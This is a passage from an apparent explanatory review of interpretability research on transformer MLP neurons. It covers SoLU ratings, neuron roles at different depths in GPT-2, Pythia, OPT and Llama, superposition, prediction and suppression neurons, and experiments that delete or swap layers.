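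In the models with up to 40 layers, raters found about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, compared with 33% and 42% at 64 layers. Raters judged 60 neurons from each model, so the gap at 64 layers is 20 neurons against 25, which could easily be chance. The gap in the smaller models is much too large and consistent to be chance.

Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank in the largest model. Its neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts that a rater can't work out in two minutes, which was the researchers' impression when they looked through the neurons. Or something about training very deep models may weaken the effect of SoLU.

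The model with LayerNorm alone scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model of the same size. LayerNorm may therefore make some neurons more interpretable, which is surprising because it seems to let superposition back in. But a sample of 60 neurons has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so LayerNorm's real effect could be close to zero or close to that of SoLU. The three raters each accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons but disagreed about the ordinary ones. Two accepted about 40% of these, and the third, who was less willing to ignore weak firings, accepted only about 20%.

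Elhage and colleagues report the ratings by model size, not by layer, so the ratings don't show whether early neurons are easier to interpret than late ones. The 80% rule also applies equally to all themes, however abstract. The raters' instructions gave the word "apple" and "any phrase relating to music" as equally good examples of a single rule, although the first is very concrete and the second is fairly abstract.

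### Neurons at different depths

The findings about depth come from a separate, much less formal part of the work, in which team members browsed neurons and followed up on interesting ones.

Anthropic's researchers began with a one-layer model, where the first MLP layer is also the last. One neuron there fires on base64, a way of encoding data as random-looking letters and digits that often appears in web addresses. Its output weights raise the scores of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lower those of English words, so when the text so far is base64, the neuron makes more base64 likely. It both recognises something in the input and directly changes the output. In larger models, which have room for steps in between, neurons near the input seem to specialise in recognising the input, and neurons near the output in changing the output.

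**Early layers.** Many early neurons respond to words that the tokenizer has split. One fires on "ing" when it completes "Trend|ing". Thousands of words end in "ing", so the neuron adds information that the token's embedding couldn't contain. Elhage and colleagues call this de-tokenization. Other early neurons distinguish different uses of the same token. Three fire on "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none of them fires on the English verb. The token has the same embedding in all four languages, so the model has to use the surrounding text to identify the word. Likewise, different neurons respond to "<" in Python code, web pages and chat logs.

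**Middle layers.** One middle-layer neuron fires on numbers, written as digits or words, but only when they count people. It should respond to "twelve" in "twelve passengers" but not in "twelve chairs". The neuron is abstract in a fairly strict sense, because it responds to many different tokens that share a meaning and not to the same tokens when they mean something else. Another abstract feature responds to any clause that describes music. Not all middle-layer neurons are of this kind. One appears to help the model keep track of columns in tables drawn with plain text characters.

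**Late layers.** Some late neurons help write words that are split into several tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call re-tokenization. One, in the last layer of its model, fires on "st" and raises the score of "rag", to help write "st|rag|glers". Another fires on "n" and raises the score of "app", to help write "n|app|ies". Elhage and colleagues compare such neurons to extra entries in the output vocabulary. The model has no token for "nappies", but a neuron that raises the score of the next piece at the right moment has a similar effect. The right moment depends on the earlier tokens, since "n" can begin many words.

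Some neurons in the early layers combine tokens into words, and some in the late layers do the reverse, splitting words into tokens. Elhage and colleagues call this a duality, which they noticed but did not investigate in detail.

### Words or common sequences of tokens

The observations about late neurons are better supported than the re-tokenization explanation for them. For example, a neuron might fire on "n" and raise the score of "app". On the re-tokenization account, the residual stream already represents the word "nappies", and the neuron helps convert it into tokens. But the neuron might only reflect how often "app" follows "n" in certain contexts, which wouldn't require the model to represent the whole word.

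Small models show that the simpler alternative is possible. In a one-layer transformer, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*) found a feature that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". That model has no earlier MLP that could have represented the disease first. Elhage and colleagues seem aware of the ambiguity. They write that neurons of this type can be interpreted as decoding a word when they occur late in a network, so the interpretation rests partly on their position.

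A direct test would be to replace the word represented in the residual stream, leave the token "n" unchanged, and check whether the neuron stops firing. Elhage and colleagues don't report such a test. They also don't identify a middle-layer neuron or direction that represents "stragglers" or "nappies", so nobody has traced one word from assembly to output in these models.

### The comparison with image networks

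Elhage and colleagues write that neurons at different depths of a language model play very different roles, as features at different depths of convolutional image networks do. Knowing roughly what kinds of features to expect in a layer had helped a great deal in studying InceptionV1, and they hoped it would help with language models too.

The claim is only that roles change with depth in both kinds of network, not that they change in the same way. The first part of the sequence does look similar. An early neuron that combines "Trend" and "ing" resembles a unit that combines short edges into a curve, and in both networks later units respond to more general things. But InceptionV1 outputs a label, so it has no counterpart to re-tokenization.

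Elhage and colleagues noticed two other parallels with image networks. Many early neurons fit the pattern "token X in language Y", so they may form a family, like the curve detectors that differ only in angle. The models also had neurons for famous people and for regions of the world, similar to those in CLIP. Elhage and colleagues suggest that CLIP developed such neurons because it had to match images with text. If so, the similarity arises partly because both networks learned from language, which makes it weaker evidence that image networks in general work like language models.

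A neuron in a small model sometimes appears to split into several in a larger one. For example, a small model may have one neuron for hexadecimal text (numbers written with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F), where a larger one has a separate neuron for the character "3" in such text. Similarly, a general neuron for German tokens that could be mistaken for English is replaced by neurons for individual words, such as "die". How specific a neuron is therefore depends on the size of the model as well as on the layer. The examples of early, middle and late neurons come from a mixture of models with 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, so comparing them can't separate the effects of size and layer.

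The team didn't try to be rigorous or systematic in this part, and calls the overall pattern "very preliminary". It gives no counts of how many neurons in each layer do which job, so an early layer might contain many abstract neurons that went unmentioned. It also gives no comparison with ordinary models, because it had been unable to find most of what it describes before it trained SoLU models.

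### Layer by layer in a small SoLU model

*Neuron to Graph*, by Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), provides some of the missing numbers. They studied every MLP neuron in a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer. The model is much smaller than those in which Anthropic found its examples, but they measured all its layers in the same way.

Foote and colleagues' program starts with ten of the 20 passages on which a neuron fires most strongly. It cuts each passage down to the shortest stretch that still produces at least half the original activation, then masks one token at a time to find which ones the activation depends on. It uses a second language model to find replacements for these important tokens and keeps those that still make the neuron fire. The result is a graph of token sequences that should activate the neuron. Foote and colleagues then used the graph to predict where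 the neuron would fire in the other ten passages.

They compared it with two simpler methods. One records only which tokens the neuron fired on. The other also requires the five preceding tokens to match exactly. The table gives the share of firings caught for exact matching, and F1 scores for the other two methods. An F1 score combines the share of firings a method catches with the share of its predictions that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

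| Layer | Graph (F1) | Token only (F1) | Exact sequence (share caught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 26% |

A short list of tokens with a little context predicts a neuron's behaviour fairly well in the first layers, but less and less well in later ones. When the researchers removed preceding tokens one by one, they found that neurons in later layers needed a much longer stretch of text to become active than those in early layers.

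One neuron in layer 4, for example, depends on the phrase "category: reptiles" and, at varying distances, on the token "idae", the ending of scientific names such as Gekkonidae. In *N2G*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested 50 random neurons per layer and found the same decline. They also found a layer 3 neuron that responds to text about software licences.

These results are good evidence for the account of early neurons, but weaker evidence that later neurons are more abstract. A list of tokens will fail for a neuron that responds to many tokens with a shared meaning, but also for a polysemantic neuron whose tokens have nothing in common, or for one whose behaviour ten passages don't cover. Depth doesn't fully determine a neuron's role. The program found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly the same behaviour, including one pair with a neuron in layer 1 and another in layer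 4.

In the last layer, the share of firings that exact matching catches jumps from 16% to 26%. Foote and colleagues think this is because later neurons need longer and more specific context. The jump would also fit neurons that fire partway through particular words, as re-tokenization neurons do. The graphs describe only what activates a neuron, not its effect on the output, so they can't show which explanation is right.

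### What strong activations leave out

The raters at Anthropic and Foote and colleagues' program both relied on the passages that activate a neuron most. Elhage and colleagues also checked weaker activations, to see whether LayerNorm was bringing hidden features back. One of them studied a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially before parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand passages, from before and after the LayerNorm, by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, far more of the passages from after the LayerNorm were unrelated to the description. He knew which set each passage came from, so his expectations may have influenced the sorting, but the team considered the difference too striking to be an illusion.

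Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) later looked for hidden features in a one-layer SoLU model at a hackathon. In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, they searched for neurons with little activity before the LayerNorm but a large effect on the output after it. They removed the weakest 10% of activations one at a time and found no distinct group whose removal did unusual damage. This is only weak evidence against smuggling, because the work was quick and unchecked, and removing any one neuron should do little harm if a feature is spread over many.

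After publication, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about their rating method. They had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning when it fires strongly would usually have one clear meaning in general. Further experiments made this seem less likely, particularly for models designed to have clear strong activations. SoLU is such a design because it preserves strong activations and suppresses weak ones. The raters saw only the strong activations, so the rise from 35% to 60% shows that more neurons have a recognisable main feature, but those neurons may also respond to other features.

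Ordinary neurons have the same problem. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the neurons of Google's Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing its activations. The neurons were about as easy to interpret as the transcoder features when the comparison used only the strongest activations, but did noticeably worse when it sampled from the full range.

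This only partly weakens the depth findings. The "die" neurons and the neuron for numbers of people still show that the models represent these features, even if the same neurons also do other things. But the examples can't provide a full list of what a layer represents, because features in the lower tier don't show up in them.

### From new architectures to dictionaries

SoLU did not become standard. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still calls SoLU models uncommon, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the smuggling problem as a reason to restrict the whole network instead of a single component, for example by training the network with few connections.

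Anthropic gave up on designing models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues explain that the team had even trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, since features can't overlap across neurons, but many neurons were still polysemantic.

A small calculation shows why. Imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and text with four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and has to guess among three tokens in the rest. Its average loss is

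$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess, but only ever between two tokens:

$$\ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The loss is lower in the second case, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would give every neuron in a language model a single meaning, because training to predict the next token rewards mixing features.

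They turned to sparse autoencoders instead, which don't change the model. They extracted 4,096 features from an ordinary one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. This time, a blinded rater scored examples from the whole range of activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Weak activations remained less clear than strong ones. When a feature for Arabic script was strongly active, the text was Arabic script 98% of the time, compared with only 25% when the feature was barely active.

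The features included ones for base64, hexadecimal text and text in capitals, all of which Elhage and colleagues had found as neurons in one-layer SoLU models. This is good evidence that SoLU made existing kinds of features easier to see rather than creating them. But the evidence comes from one-layer models, so it can't confirm that the features of ordinary models are arranged by depth in the same way.

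*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may have abandoned neurons too readily. The team looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly when the researchers set the other neurons to their average activation. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the output of the MLP, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. A neuron can evidently help explain a particular behaviour even if it has several meanings across all text.

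How useful neurons are may depend on depth. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski counted how often an active transcoder feature closely matched a single neuron. The share was near zero in the early layers and rose to more than half in the middle layers. They caution that the early figures vary with how the transcoder was trained, but one possible reason for the low early share is that early neurons are more polysemantic. That would fit Anthropic's experience before SoLU, when its researchers found the first MLP layer the hardest to understand.

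## Neurons in ordinary language models: GPT-2, Pythia and OPT

Elhage and colleagues found different roles for early, middle and late neurons in models they had altered with SoLU to make neurons easier to interpret. Most language models don't use SoLU, and their neurons are more often polysemantic, so the same roles might be missing or just harder to see. Several teams have looked for these roles in ordinary models, the first more than a year before the SoLU report.

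### Broad inputs, specific outputs

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) compared each MLP neuron to an entry in a memory. The neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain texts, and its output weights are a value that shifts the prediction. They picked ten random neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 and labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a recurring topic.

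The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 onwards, and a neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. In a larger test on 1,600 neurons, deleting the last token of a passage affected neurons in the upper layers less, which also suggests they depend less on a particular word.

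The semantic patterns continue to the last layer, whereas in the SoLU report late neurons turn ideas back into tokens. The two findings are compatible, because a late neuron can respond to a broad kind of context and still promote one particular token. Geva and colleagues also used the unembedding to find the token that each neuron promotes most, and checked whether it was the next token in the neuron's top passage. It almost never was in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens. One neuron in layer 15 promotes "each", which was the next word in 68% of its top 50 passages, including one about bees and wasps that "resemble each" other.

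This study is small, with one annotator per neuron, and it covers only the strongest activations. But it shows the same shift from words towards topics that Elhage and colleagues described, in a model that had not been redesigned to make its neurons easier to interpret.

### Tokens and phrases in the early layers

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) used counts instead of human labels to study neurons in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, which often outputs exactly zero, so it is clear whether a neuron is on or off. Across more than 20 million tokens of varied text, many neurons in the first half of the network never turned on, while the second half had almost none of these "dead" neurons. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were dead.

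Many of the active neurons in the first half were token detectors. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if a group of at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations, and if it activated at least 95% of the times one of them appeared. The tokens in a group were usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". The largest model had 5,351 token detectors among its more than two million neurons. Each layer's detectors covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but successive layers covered mostly different ones, so together they covered more than 10,000.

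These neurons also affect which token the model predicts next. The "weather" neuron, in layer 5, raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that activate them. Some early neurons therefore both recognise the current token and start to replace it with a prediction of the next one.

Other neurons fit none of the three roles in the SoLU report. Some respond only to a token's position in the text. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons respond to different ranges of positions and together cover every position. The exception among the models is the 350-million-parameter OPT, which has no dead neurons and no comparable sparsity in its early layers, probably because it applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP block instead of before.

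Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers can have dedicated neurons because there is a limited number of simple patterns to detect, while later layers have to represent a much larger number of fine-grained concepts with their neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found something close to the opposite in Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI. They trained classifiers, each limited to a few neurons, to detect more than 100 features from neuron activations. If a classifier does well with a single neuron, that neuron carries most of the information about the feature.

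One set of features was 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose two parts mean something different separately. The researchers found many early neurons that fired on "social security" but not on "social" or "security" in other combinations. On a wider range of text, each of these neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, so none was dedicated to "social security".

The model can still identify the phrase by combining neurons. Suppose three neurons each fire with strength 1 on "social security" and on 100 other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their activations then sum to 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for everything else. In Pythia, summing the activations of three real neurons separated the phrase almost perfectly from all other token combinations that the researchers observed. This is superposition, and it suits two-token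 phrases well because only one can end at any given position, so the neurons never have to represent two at once.

The weights give indirect evidence that superposition is concentrated in early layers. Small models that store phrases in superposition should have large input weights and strongly negative constant terms, which keep a neuron off unless several inputs activate it together. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers. Superposition there would explain why Anthropic's team made so little progress on the first MLP layer of ordinary models.

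The results for OPT and Pythia conflict less than they seem. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so a model could have dedicated neurons for some common tokens and still need superposition for phrases. The largest OPT model is also almost ten times the size of the largest Pythia model in the comparison, and larger OPT models had more dedicated neurons.

### Context neurons in the middle layers

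Gurnee and colleagues also looked for features of whole passages, such as being written in French or in Python. They found single neurons that seemed dedicated to these features, mostly in the middle layers. For example, a neuron in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model fires on the word "return" only if the surrounding text is Go code. Many programming languages use "return", so the neuron helps tell these uses apart.

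When the researchers set the French neuron in the smallest model to zero, the prediction loss on French text rose by 8% and hardly changed on other text. In the largest model, which has about 40 times as many neurons, removing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. These neurons affect predictions, but any single one matters little in a large model. The researchers caution that they can't prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron, for example, also fires on French names in English text, and a random sample would probably miss any rare second meaning.

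Being in French is a broad property of a text but not a very abstract one. It is much easier to detect than whether a number counts people, which one middle neuron in the SoLU report responds to. The Pythia results support the claim that middle neurons respond to wider context, but they are weaker evidence that these neurons represent abstract concepts.

### The same neuron at the same depth

If depth determines what neurons do, retraining a model from a different random start should put similar neurons at similar depths. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting weights. Each copy has 24 layers and 98,304 MLP neurons. For each neuron in one copy, the researchers found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100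 million tokens. From that correlation they subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons together.

Only 1,253 neurons, or about 1.3%, had a difference above 0.5, the threshold for calling a neuron "universal". But across all neurons, the best match tended to be at a similar depth. Because this pattern comes from all the neurons, not ones picked to fit a description, it is better evidence that neurons specialise by depth than any set of examples.

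The universal neurons also fell into recognisable families. Most single-token neurons and many position neurons were in the first two layers, and neurons that responded to the previous token were most common in layers 4 to 6. But neurons for grammatical features, such as plurals and negation, appeared throughout the network.

GPT-2 small had a larger share of universal neurons, 4.2%, which may mean that they become rarer as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues connect this with a 2023 finding by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI that a smaller share of neurons had good plain-language explanations in larger models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that universal neurons become more common during training, notably in deeper layers. Removing those in early layers changes the model's predictions especially strongly, though perhaps only because so many layers come after them.

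### Prediction and suppression neurons

For late neurons, the effect on the output is more informative than the text that activates them. It also takes no human judgement to measure. The starting point is again the product of a neuron's output weights and the unembedding:

$$e = w^{\text{out}}\, W_U$$

Most of the resulting effects on token scores are small. What matters is whether a few tokens stand out, and in which direction. Two standard statistics measure this, where $e_t$ is the effect on token $t$, $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $\mu$ the mean of the effects and $s$ their standard deviation:

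$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{e_t-\mu}{s}\right)^4 \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{e_t-\mu}{s}\right)^3$$

The fourth power makes kurtosis large when a few values lie far from the rest, on either side. The third power keeps the sign, so skew shows which side they are on. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 and a skew of 0. The following values are for three imaginary neurons in a model with only 1,000 tokens:

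| Effect on the scores | Kurtosis | Skew | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 tokens by 1, leaves the rest alone | 98 | 9.8 | 0.01 |
| Lowers 10 tokens by 1, leaves the rest alone | 98 | −9.8 | 0.01 |
| Raises 500 tokens by 1, lowers 500 by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gurnee and colleagues call the first kind a prediction neuron, the second a suppression neuron and the third a partition neuron. One prediction neuron in GPT-2 medium raises the scores of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. One suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening bracket. One partition neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't.

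They calculated these statistics for every neuron in all five copies of GPT-2 medium. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, until suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the very end. The pattern was nearly the same in all five copies. Because GPT-2 has tied embeddings, a neuron that writes in the direction of a word such as "year" might be representing that word in the input instead of predicting it. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and the results were largely the same.

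Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the counts to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint of the model, peaked in number about 85% of the way through and then declined. Suppression neurons were densest in the last few layers. The logit lens prediction began moving quickly toward the final output at about the depth where prediction neurons appeared, which suggests that these neurons help turn the model's features into a prediction.

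The depth at which prediction and suppression neurons appear is much more consistent across models than their number. In Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons. These shares are five to eight times those in GPT-2 and three to seven times those in Pythia. Most late neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia therefore belong to neither type, and they affect the output either by influencing many tokens or by acting through later layers.

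Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress than when it doesn't. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years tends to fire just before a year. The researchers think that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate than one neuron could.

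Lad and colleagues tested this idea on the ending "-ing" in GPT-2 XL. They trained classifiers to predict whether the next token would be "ing", using the activations of 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons. Classifiers that combined several neurons did better than any that used a single one, and those with several prediction neurons beat the model's average accuracy. However, the classifiers had an easier task than the model, because they only had to distinguish "ing" from all other tokens, while the model had to choose among 50,257 tokens. The benefit from combining neurons is what one would expect if the neurons make partly independent errors.

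These results confirm the SoLU report's claim that late neurons work on the output, using a measure that wishful interpretation can't bias. They don't confirm re-tokenization, because a neuron that promotes all years, or all tokens that start with a space, isn't spelling out a word that the model has already chosen. The SoLU report also didn't describe a final stage in which neurons mostly lower scores.

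### Assembling a word from its tokens

If the model de-tokenizes words, the stream at the last token of "stragglers" should represent the whole word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues tested this directly in *From Tokens to Words* (2024), mainly on Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta.

They first checked whether the model distinguishes words from nonsense. They took 10,000 real words of two or more tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words while keeping typical endings at the end. A simple classifier given only the stream at the last token was close to chance in the first layers, but reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. To test whether the model was merely recognising tokens that often occur together, they also used the second-to-last token of longer words, whose tokens also often occur together. There the classifier reached only 61%, so most of the difference between words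 and nonwords appears only when the word is complete.

Next, they randomly split ordinary one-token words into two to five pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". If the model reassembles the word, the stream at "ts" should come to resemble the embedding of "cats". At layer 15, the original word was the closest match in the vocabulary for more than 80% of words. The share fell in later layers, possibly because the stream was by then turning into a prediction of the next token.

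Words that always take several tokens have no single embedding to compare with. For these, the researchers copied the vector at the last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of words this failed at every layer, so the model may not have a single representation for every word.

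Models seem to assemble a multi-token word in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the word's last token attends much more to the preceding token than a one-token word does. The MLPs then add a vector for the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the MLP outputs that resembled the full word, and removed only those, which affected about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs made almost no difference.

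This experiment is slightly circular, because the same method selected the outputs and measured the damage. A second experiment avoids this problem by testing whether the model could still use the word's meaning. When the researchers split the names of countries in two and asked for their capitals, the model answered correctly 88% of the time. Removing random MLP outputs lowered its accuracy to 74%, while removing the outputs that carried the country's name lowered it to 41%.

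Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found evidence of the first step in the weights of GPT-2 small, without running the model. Attention consists of several parallel parts, called heads, and each head scores how strongly one token should attend to another. Part of this score depends only on the two tokens' embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$:

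$$\frac{e_i\, W^{QK}_h\, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $W^{QK}_h$ contains the weights of head $h$, and the $\sigma$ terms come from LayerNorm. For the token "iens", the researchers calculated this score for all 50,257 tokens that might come before it. In head 7 of the first layer, " sap" and "Al" scored highest, forming "sapiens" and "Aliens". The researchers also compared the scores for many tokens with how often each pair occurs in web text. Head 7's average AUROC was 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Other parts of the score favour nearby tokens, so the head attends to tokens that are close and likely to belong to the same word.

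Kamoda and colleagues point out that this explains only part of the process. When a word has its own token, the model doesn't need to collect anything from the neighbouring token, and they haven't found what switches the mechanism off in that case.

Together, these studies make de-tokenization the best-supported part of the SoLU account, although it isn't confined to the earliest layers. In Llama 2 7B, whole words are easiest to recover between about 15% and 50% of the way through the model's layers, depending on the test. The evidence also concerns attention heads and whole MLP outputs. It doesn't require any single neuron to represent a word, which fits the overlapping phrase neurons in Pythia.

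### Topic neurons in the first layer

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small that respond to the style or subject of a whole passage, which suggests that early layers do more than assemble words. One neuron distinguishes British from American English, receiving positive input from earlier tokens such as "favour", "Labour" and "NHS", and negative input from "color", "Texas" and "baseball". Others respond to astronomy, religious text or code.

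The mechanism is simple. Six of the 12 attention heads in the first layer spread their attention over a long stretch of text and depend only weakly on what it contains. Their combined input to neuron $j$ is therefore close to a weighted sum over the preceding tokens $x_i$:

$$\sum_i p_i\, c_j(x_i)$$

The weight $p_i$ depends on how far back the token is, and $c_j(x_i)$ is a fixed amount that each token contributes to the neuron. Gibson worked out these amounts from the model's weights and a single sample text. Across 1,000 other texts, the estimates had a median correlation of 0.95 with the heads' true contributions. The method can find neurons that never fired on the sample text, such as the British English neuron, so the result doesn't depend on choosing passages that happen to activate them.

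This is an exception to the rule that broad features come later. A convolutional image network could hardly have such neurons in its first layer, because the filters there are small. But these neurons need only one step of processing, which is to add up evidence from individual words. They couldn't tell "twelve passengers" from "twelve chairs" that way unless other words in the passage provided clues. Depth seems to limit the number of steps used to compute a feature more than the amount of text the feature can cover.

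It is unclear how typical these neurons are. Gibson set the selection threshold so that at least 100 neurons would pass, and measured only the input from six heads, although other inputs also activate neurons. Gurnee and colleagues searched for the single neurons that best identified a context and, in Pythia, found them mostly in the middle layers. The two results are compatible if the first layer computes a rough estimate of the context and later layers refine it.

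### Tracing a calculation through neurons

Only about one neuron in a hundred is universal by the measure used for GPT-2 medium, and many early neurons respond to long lists of unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. Arora and colleagues disagree. They found that about 200 neurons account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and they traced the two steps by which the chat version of that model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

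Their method estimates how much each neuron contributes to the answer. It selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The model's layers run from 0 to 31:

| Group | Layers of the neurons |
|---|---|
| Dallas | 0, 5 |
| Texas | 6, 21 |
| State | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Capital | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Say a capital | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
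| Say Austin | 30, 31, 31 |

The order largely matches the SoLU account. The neurons for the city named in the question are near the input, those that push the model towards naming a capital come after the midpoint, and those for the actual answer are in the last two layers. But the researchers chose these neurons by hand, and some descriptions fit only loosely. For instance, the description of one of the "Austin" neurons is about words that end in "un".

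The interventions are more convincing. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "State". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. By rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23, the researchers could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 such questions.

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should try neurons before training sparse autoencoders, which take extra compute to train and reproduce a model's activations only approximately. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar case, as its title suggests. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

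The disagreement is partly about what researchers use neurons for. A neuron's other meanings rarely matter when tracing how a model reached one particular answer, but an inventory of everything a layer represents has to include them all. In the early layers, one phrase may also be spread over several neurons, so even a complete list of neurons wouldn't be a list of features.

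## Deleting and swapping layers in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi

In experiments on whole layers rather than single neurons, Lad and colleagues removed a layer from a language model or swapped the order of two. Over most of the network, this did surprisingly little damage, though it should ruin the output if each layer does its own job and relies on the jobs before it. From the places where the damage was large, and from several other measurements, they concluded that language models probably work in four stages, beginning with the de-tokenization described in the SoLU report.

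### The two interventions

Lad and colleagues swapped or deleted whole layers, including their attention, MLP and normalisation, without retraining the model afterwards. In a model with layers 1-2-3-4-5, for example, swapping layers 3 and 4 means running the layers in the order 1-2-4-3-5, and deleting layer 3 means running 1-2-4-5.

They did this for every layer of four GPT-2 models, which have 12 to 48 layers, and four Pythia models, which have 24 or 32. They also deleted layers from three Phi models. They ran the models on one million tokens from random passages of the Pile, a large public text dataset. The June 2025 version of the paper adds Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 to the other measurements, bringing the total to 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

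One measure of damage was the KL divergence between the predictions of the intact and the altered model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $t$, and $q_t$ is the probability from the altered model. The KL divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. Lad and colleagues also counted how often both models ranked the same token first, which is a less strict measure. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 90% to 40% but no other token overtakes it, the count stays the same while the KL divergence rises. Neither measure depends on whether the original prediction was right, but scores on three standard benchmarks followed a similar trend.

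### Damage at different depths

The altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, so they usually still put the same token first. Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, severely damaged the predictions of every model. The models then spread their probability thinly over a large number of tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some of the Pythia models, while the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

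In the middle layers, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. A toy example shows why this can happen. Suppose the residual stream is a single number, 10. Layer A adds 1 to it, and layer B adds 10% of whatever it receives.

| Order | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 12.1 | none |
| B, then A | 12.0 | 0.1 |
| A deleted | 11.0 | 1.1 |
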